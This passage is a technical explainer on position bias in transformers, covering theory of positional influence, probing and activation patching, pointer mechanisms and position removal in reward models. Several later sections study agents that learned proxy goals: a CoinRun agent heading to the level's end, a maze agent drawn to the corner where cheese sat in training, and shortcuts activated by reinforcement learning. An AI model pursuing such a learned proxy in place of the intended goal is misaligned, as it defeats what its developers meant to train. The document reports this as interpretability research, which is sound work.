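Distant tokens have more routes through the network, so influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is one less than the number of layers and m is the strength of the distance penalty. In a 25-layer network, the peak is about 228 tokens back when m = 0.1 and about 14 when m = 1. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger distance penalty moves it towards the end.

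### The shape before training

Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the U-shape exists before training, when a transformer's weights are still random. Random vectors match one another about equally well, so attention at that stage is nearly uniform, as in the four-token example. RoPE makes no difference then, because rotating a random direction gives another random direction.

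Chowdhury derives an exact formula for N after any number of layers, leaving out the feed-forward and normalization steps because they act on each token separately. A test on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with 2,048 input tokens measured how much a small change at each position affected the last token's final vector. The formula ranked the positions almost exactly as the measurements did, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE left the ranking almost unchanged.

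But his description of the middle as a "dead zone" that shrinks factorially with depth is misleading. That rate applies only to influence that passes through attention in every layer. Routes that skip some layers give the middle much more influence. The measured peak was only about 100 times as high as the lowest point, whereas the factorial for 24 layers would be about 10²².

After ordinary training, the ratio was about 1,000, so the valley had become deeper. The trained model had also learned to respond to changes in content, with sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, but the broad U shape remained beneath these peaks.

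These ratios don't directly measure how often a model forgets facts. Qwen3-1.7B, a larger and newer relative of Chowdhury's test model, lost at most 6.8 points in English when Li and colleagues moved the correct document. A trained model can give a relevant token a high attention weight wherever that token appears, and an average over many texts can hide this. Chowdhury says that his measure of influence doesn't measure retrieval accuracy.

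### Why deep models don't collapse

A residual connection alone doesn't preserve the last token's influence if the network is deep enough. The table continues the four-token example and shows the last token's weights on the original tokens, in percent.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Attention only, 10 layers | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
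| Attention share 1/2 in every layer, 2 layers | 25.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Attention share 1/2 in every layer, 10 layers | 87.4 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Attention share 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, unlimited layers | 25.3 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 41.8 |

The U has disappeared by the tenth layer if attention's share is constant, but it remains at any depth if the share halves with each layer. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the first token gets all the weight when the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + … is infinite, where λ_t is attention's share in layer t. When the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of the weight. Wu and colleagues' result is the case in which every λ_t is 1.

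The proof needs bounds similar to those of Wu and colleagues, plus a limit on how strongly positional encoding can favor one token over another. It concerns networks of unlimited depth, and Herasimchyk and colleagues don't show that the shares in real models would have a finite sum. They do show that real models, with at most 80 layers in their tests, haven't mixed enough to collapse.

They estimated the share λ_t in ten trained models from how much attention contributes to the length of the vectors in each layer, then used the estimates to predict the influence of every position. The prediction error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the prompt's length. It averaged 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with a constant share of one half and 0.09 with the estimated shares. When they strengthened or weakened attention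 in six models, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

The predictions for the ALiBi models didn't use the content of the text. Those for the RoPE models used attention patterns averaged over real text, which include effects of training, so their success doesn't show that the architecture alone produces the shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues, like Chowdhury, don't settle how influence relates to retrieval.

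In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) show that the causal mask can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither produces a U-shape for every set of weights, task and dataset.

The U-shaped curve can also appear without a causal mask on the input. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder processes the documents in both directions. On prompts within its training length, its best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points, which fits the theory, but the curve appeared on longer prompts. Something else must have caused it, perhaps difficulty with distances the model hadn't encountered in training. Another possible cause is internal position codes that blur in the middle of a list.

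### A tilt without a coincidence

The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training. An untrained transformer's bias towards the beginning and end of its context can't come from such a coincidence, because the model has had no training data. The bias therefore isn't a proxy in the CoinRun sense, and the untrained network also lacks the skill to pursue one.

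Training could still favor and strengthen a network's initial bias toward the beginning and end of the context. If useful facts in the training text are often in those positions, the bias helps from the first step, and training would put little pressure on the network to lose it.

Wu and colleagues observed this kind of selection in small attention networks that had to find a matching item among eight. The match came first in half of the training examples and last in the other half. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favor only the first position. With positional encoding, they learned to favor both and did worst when the match was in the middle. The architecture thus affected which of the two equally common positions a network could learn to favor.

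To find out how much of a preference comes from the data, an experimenter can spread the relevant facts evenly over all positions during training. When Wu and colleagues did this, their networks still favored earlier items, deeper networks more strongly, but the U-shape didn't appear. BERT, by contrast, has no causal mask and showed no preference for the first sentence after ordinary training, so the strong preference that Ko and colleagues found must have come mainly from their skewed training set.

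## Internal representations of order, letter and content

A model has to keep track of position even when it has no position bias. If yellow is the third option in the question about corn, the model must find the letter next to the third option, so it probably represents "third" internally. This representation would be a pointer, because the content determines its value and the model uses it to look up the letter. With a location proxy, by contrast, training fixes the location and the model takes whatever content is there.

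Researchers who find a representation of position inside a model therefore also have to find out what sets its value. So far they have found many pointers but little that looks like a target.

### Reading a vector and replacing it

*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, uses questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", with the options (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown, followed by "Answer: (". The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer updates for each token.

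A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. Researchers collect the vectors r at one layer and one kind of token, such as the line break after each option, over many questions. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(this option is correct) = σ(w·r + b),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the probe works on new questions, the vectors contain information about which option is correct, but the model may not use it.

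Activation patching tests whether the model uses a vector. The researchers run the model on the question above, where the answer is A, and save a vector. They then run it on a version with white and brown exchanged, where the answer is D, and replace the vector at the same layer and token with the saved one. If the model now answers A, that vector can determine the answer. The usual score is

(patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched),

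where each term is the model's score for "A". If this score is 10 in the source run, 2 in the second run and 8 after patching, the patch has restored 75% of the difference.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports such a test on Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Replacing the last token's vector at layer 24 switched the answer to color questions, but replacing it at earlier layers didn't.

A successful patch is ambiguous if the first option is always labeled A, because the vector could encode either "first" or "A". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding mechanisms inside models, removes this ambiguity by changing the letters. Suppose the source prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X, and the third is right. The prompt receiving the patch labels its options A to D, and the first is right. The model should answer C if the copied information is the position, and R if it is the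 letter. A method that learns which directions of the vector to copy could separate position from letter in many layers.

### Heads that find the correct letter

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, then copies information from the tokens whose keys match best.

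Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on six MMLU subjects it handles well. They calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward block directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of these 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

Some of the 45 heads are called "correct letter" heads. At the last token, they attend to the letter next to the right option and raise that letter's score. Other heads attend to the right option's text and supply information for the query, so the correct letter heads apparently rely on them to identify that option.

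The query could represent "the fourth item" or "D". To find out which, Lieberum and colleagues first reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions, which didn't harm the heads' performance. This shows that the heads need little beyond these dimensions to tell the labels apart. The number three is unsurprising, because the differences between four labels span at most three dimensions.

They then replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P. A signal that encoded only an item's place in the list should have worked as well as before, and one that encoded only the letter should have failed. The reduced version kept between a third and a half of its benefit, so the pointer seems to combine an item's place in the list with its letter. That place probably isn't counted from the start of the text, because the vectors also worked in prompts of other lengths, where the letters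 were at different distances from the start.

Chinchilla also has "single letter" heads, which mostly attend to one fixed letter whichever option is right. These heads could produce a letter habit without any representation of position, although Lieberum and colleagues didn't test this. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Li and Gao substantially reduced the habit of answering "A" in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, by changing a single vector in a feed-forward layer.

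Familiar letters can also have an advantage even when they aren't in the prompt. When the options had the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes first gave high internal scores to A, B, C and D and switched to the prompt's labels only in a late layer. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a related effect in models that take images. Their label-copying heads attend more decisively to some sets of labels, and the models are more accurate with those sets.

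### Right inside, wrong in the output

A model's bias toward certain option letters can hide a correct answer it has already computed. In *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues searched 24 models for attention heads that select options by content. For each head, they compared the last token's query with the key at the end of each option, leaving out positional encodings, and took the option with the best match as the head's choice.

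The best single head was up to 27.4 points more accurate than the model's own answers on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, and up to 49.8 points more accurate on a dialogue test. Switching such heads off reduced the model's accuracy to nearly random. The models evidently used these heads but sometimes lost the right choice in later layers. Some of the bias enters earlier, because the heads' own choices also sometimes favored certain options.

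*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises and answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its eighteenth layer could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning it scored the valid conclusion higher in 96% of valid–invalid pairs. If always-A training taught a model only to write "A", the right option might likewise still be readable from its internal vectors, even though the output did not depend on it.

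### A place first, a letter later

Wong and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option, using 90% of a set of 2,365 school science questions. A probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer".

These probes could have learned to detect either an option's position or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, kept the texts in place and applied the same probes without retraining them. Suppose the options were now (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown. A probe that detects position should still output the first option, while one that detects letters should output C.

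The probes continued to identify the right position but not the letter at the line break, whereas just before the answer they identified the letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach its letter later.

Patching suggests that the early signal, though readable, doesn't control the letter by itself. Copying the winner's directions at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, and the same operation changed the answer only at the final "(". The model may go back to the individual options when it has to answer.

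Another of their experiments fits this idea. At the line break after each option, they found a direction that separates right options from wrong ones. They then swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, along with the two options' values in this direction. The patch moved Llama 87% of the way to the wrong option's letter, and Qwen 45%.

Wong and colleagues infer that the direction is tied to the letter, because copying values between options with the same text had almost no effect. But an option with the same text is right in both prompts, so the copying hardly changes the value. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as right, whatever its letter, and the model then looks up the letter of the marked option.

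A bias toward a list position could enter while the model evaluates the options, for example if it always scored the first one too high. In both models, the vectors at the first option's label stand apart from the others, even after relabeling, but this may only be because the first option has nothing before it to compare with. A bias toward a letter could enter later, when the model converts the winning option into its letter. The two biases may be harder to separate in Qwen, whose label vectors reflect alphabetical order as well as list order. Wong and colleagues didn't measure position bias, so their results don't show whether either bias enters at these points.

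### Three pointers and twenty groups

If a model looks something up by its place in a text, copying the pointer into a new text should return whatever is at that place in the new text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports an example in which the answer was "coffee" in one story and "tea" in another, but copying the pointer vector from the second story into the first produced "beer". Since neither original answer was "beer", the vector must have indicated where to look.

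Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three kinds of pointer. One of their examples is the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second text with the same words, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copy the last token's vector from the second text into the first, and each kind of pointer then predicts a different answer.

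| Pointer | What it carries from the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the name in the question, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a link to the answer word, pie | pie |
| None copied | – | tea |

The reflexive pointer is useful when the answer comes before its clue. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the token "Tim" can't contain a link to "tea", because the model processes "Tim" first. The model therefore needs another way to retrieve the name.

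The results in the table don't distinguish the reflexive pointer from the answer word itself. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that wasn't in the first text. Copying the vector from the usual layer didn't make the model output "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that had no match in the first text, and the later one contained the word itself.

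The nine models tested had 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups in the text, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. The other two pointers accounted for many of the others, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated.

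To predict all of these answers together, the researchers gave group i the score

score(i) = w × bell curve around the positional group + bonus if i is the lexical group + bonus if i is the reflexive group.

The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wider in the middle. This model scored about 0.95 for agreement with Gemma's probabilities, where 1 means identical predictions. A rule that always followed the positional pointer exactly scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

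When the positional pointer fails, the answer tends to come from a neighboring group, so the model's weakness in the middle doesn't look like a preference for the ends. An agent with a fixed target would be drawn to the same place whatever the question. The U-shape here describes how precisely the model can indicate a position, while the one from transformer theory describes how much influence each position has.

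Filler text makes the pointer less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler among the groups, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical pointer also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models lose facts in the middle of long texts.

### Moving a pointer on purpose

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a position can select content in a language model. Each prompt contains facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", followed by a question about one of them. Zhou measured how the last token's vector changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many texts to get an "ordinal vector".

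Adding an ordinal vector to a question about a new list of four facts should make the model answer with the fact at a different position in the list. This happened in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length worked in at most 0.01% of cases. Since the new lists had different names and foods, the ordinal vector couldn't have contained the answer.

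The model represents position by the order of facts, which Zhou separated from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's vector was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position than to that for the name's position.

Positions in the middle are harder to reach because their typical vectors are closer together. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the model past the midpoint between two such vectors 2.3% of the time if they are 4 units apart, and 15.9% of the time if they are 2 units apart. The first fact's vector is the most isolated, so it is the easiest to reach.

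This advantage needn't come from a reward or a skewed answer key. Zhou examined saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its initial training and found that the order-of-facts code had appeared by 42 billion tokens, before the model answered reliably. Still, the question sets the pointer in these experiments, and the first fact isn't a goal in itself.

If a model represents the right answer's position while writing a quiz question, that representation can't be a pointer to an existing option, because the model hasn't written the options yet. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that probes on the model's vectors at the question's tokens predicted the right answer's position better than chance. At the best layer, steering Llama-3.2-3B at one of these tokens moved the right answer from A to B in about 22% of 200 questions.

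This is the closest a language model comes to choosing a position in advance. But the prompt in the main probing test asked for balanced answers, so a model may only have been tracking how often it had used each position. A model also doesn't give up a right answer to reach its planned position in a quiz, because the right answer can go anywhere.

### Removing position from reward models

If a position preference has its own direction inside a model, removing that direction should remove the preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this with five reward models, which score answers for use in training other models.

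They placed the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn and saved each reward model's final vector h. For each position, they subtracted the average vector for right answers elsewhere from the average for right answers there. After making these directions perpendicular and giving them length 1, they removed them:

h_new = h − Σ (p_k · h) p_k.

With h = (3, 4) and a single direction p = (1, 0), for example, the new vector is (0, 4).

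The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions on multiple-choice GSM8K questions, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is also a special case because it can barely judge these problems. It chose the right worked solution to GSM8K problems over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, the same as guessing. Removing position information may only have stopped it from favoring one position when it guessed.

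The other models' vectors may still contain position information, even though the changes in these models were small. If the reward is a linear function of the final vector, removing the directions makes the average reward for right answers equal at every position, at least on the questions used to find the directions. Any remaining spread must then come from other sources, such as the rewards for wrong answers or position effects that vary with the question, which are harder to remove than a fixed bonus for each position.

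In this test the letters always matched the slots, so the directions could represent either one. Fein and colleagues also listed the options in a sentence without letters and compared accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came last. Removing the corresponding direction reduced the accuracy gap on GSM8K from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Since the gap appeared without letters, at least some of the preference is for a place in the list.

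### The cheese channels and the old corner

The maze agent seemed to need something inside it to keep the corner influencing its moves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks from Koch and colleagues' experiments. During that network's training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the moved cheese and the top-right corner split, this network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It usually headed for the cheese when the cheese was close, and otherwise for the corner. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

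About halfway through, the network represents each maze as 128 grids of numbers called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. When they replaced the values in these channels with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%.

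Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer, in a single channel, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, so that corner still influenced the agent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

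These channels represent the location of the intended goal, but there is weaker evidence that the agent internally represents the corner. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" from the difference between a maze and a version whose open squares reached higher up. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the top right, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to do so.

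One possible reason is that the corner never moves. The network has to locate the cheese in every maze, but it could store a preference for the corner in the fixed weights of later layers. A language model could likewise favor the first option through fixed weights, without a separate signal that researchers can find and remove. Even the maze network therefore only partly meets the fifth condition for a location goal, that something inside represents the place.

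### The missing study of a trained shortcut

Zhou's ordinal vectors are the closest match to the cheese edits, since both redirect a network to another place, while the current input determines what is there. There is no comparable language-model study of a learned preference like the one for the corner. Nobody appears to have examined the internal representations of a model that researchers deliberately trained to use a position shortcut.

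Several studies come close to locating a position shortcut inside a model. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) skews the right answers towards certain options to test a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, but this part of the work examines the model's behavior rather than its internal representations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses patching to study a shortcut that reinforcement learning had activated in Qwen, and locates it mainly in the feed-forward blocks. However, that shortcut relies on recalling memorized answers rather than on position.

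*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. Training reorganized how the middle layers represented whose turn it was, but steering the model along the direction representing the turn didn't by itself change its moves. A similar study of a position shortcut would therefore need patching or steering as well as probes.

The always-A models would be good subjects because each has a counterpart trained on the same questions with shuffled answers. A researcher could give both models the scrambled corn question, with the options B pink, D yellow, A grey and C blue. If the always-A model had learned only to write "A", probes should still identify yellow as the correct answer after the list, and the two models should differ mainly near the output.

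Patching could then separate the letter from the slot. The researcher would take an ordinary A-to-D question for which the always-A model had chosen A, and copy the last token's vector from it into the scrambled question. The model should answer "A" if the vector carries the letter, and "B" if it carries a pointer to the first slot. If the model answered "B", the researcher would next change the pointer to "second" and test whether the model chose the second option on unrelated questions too.
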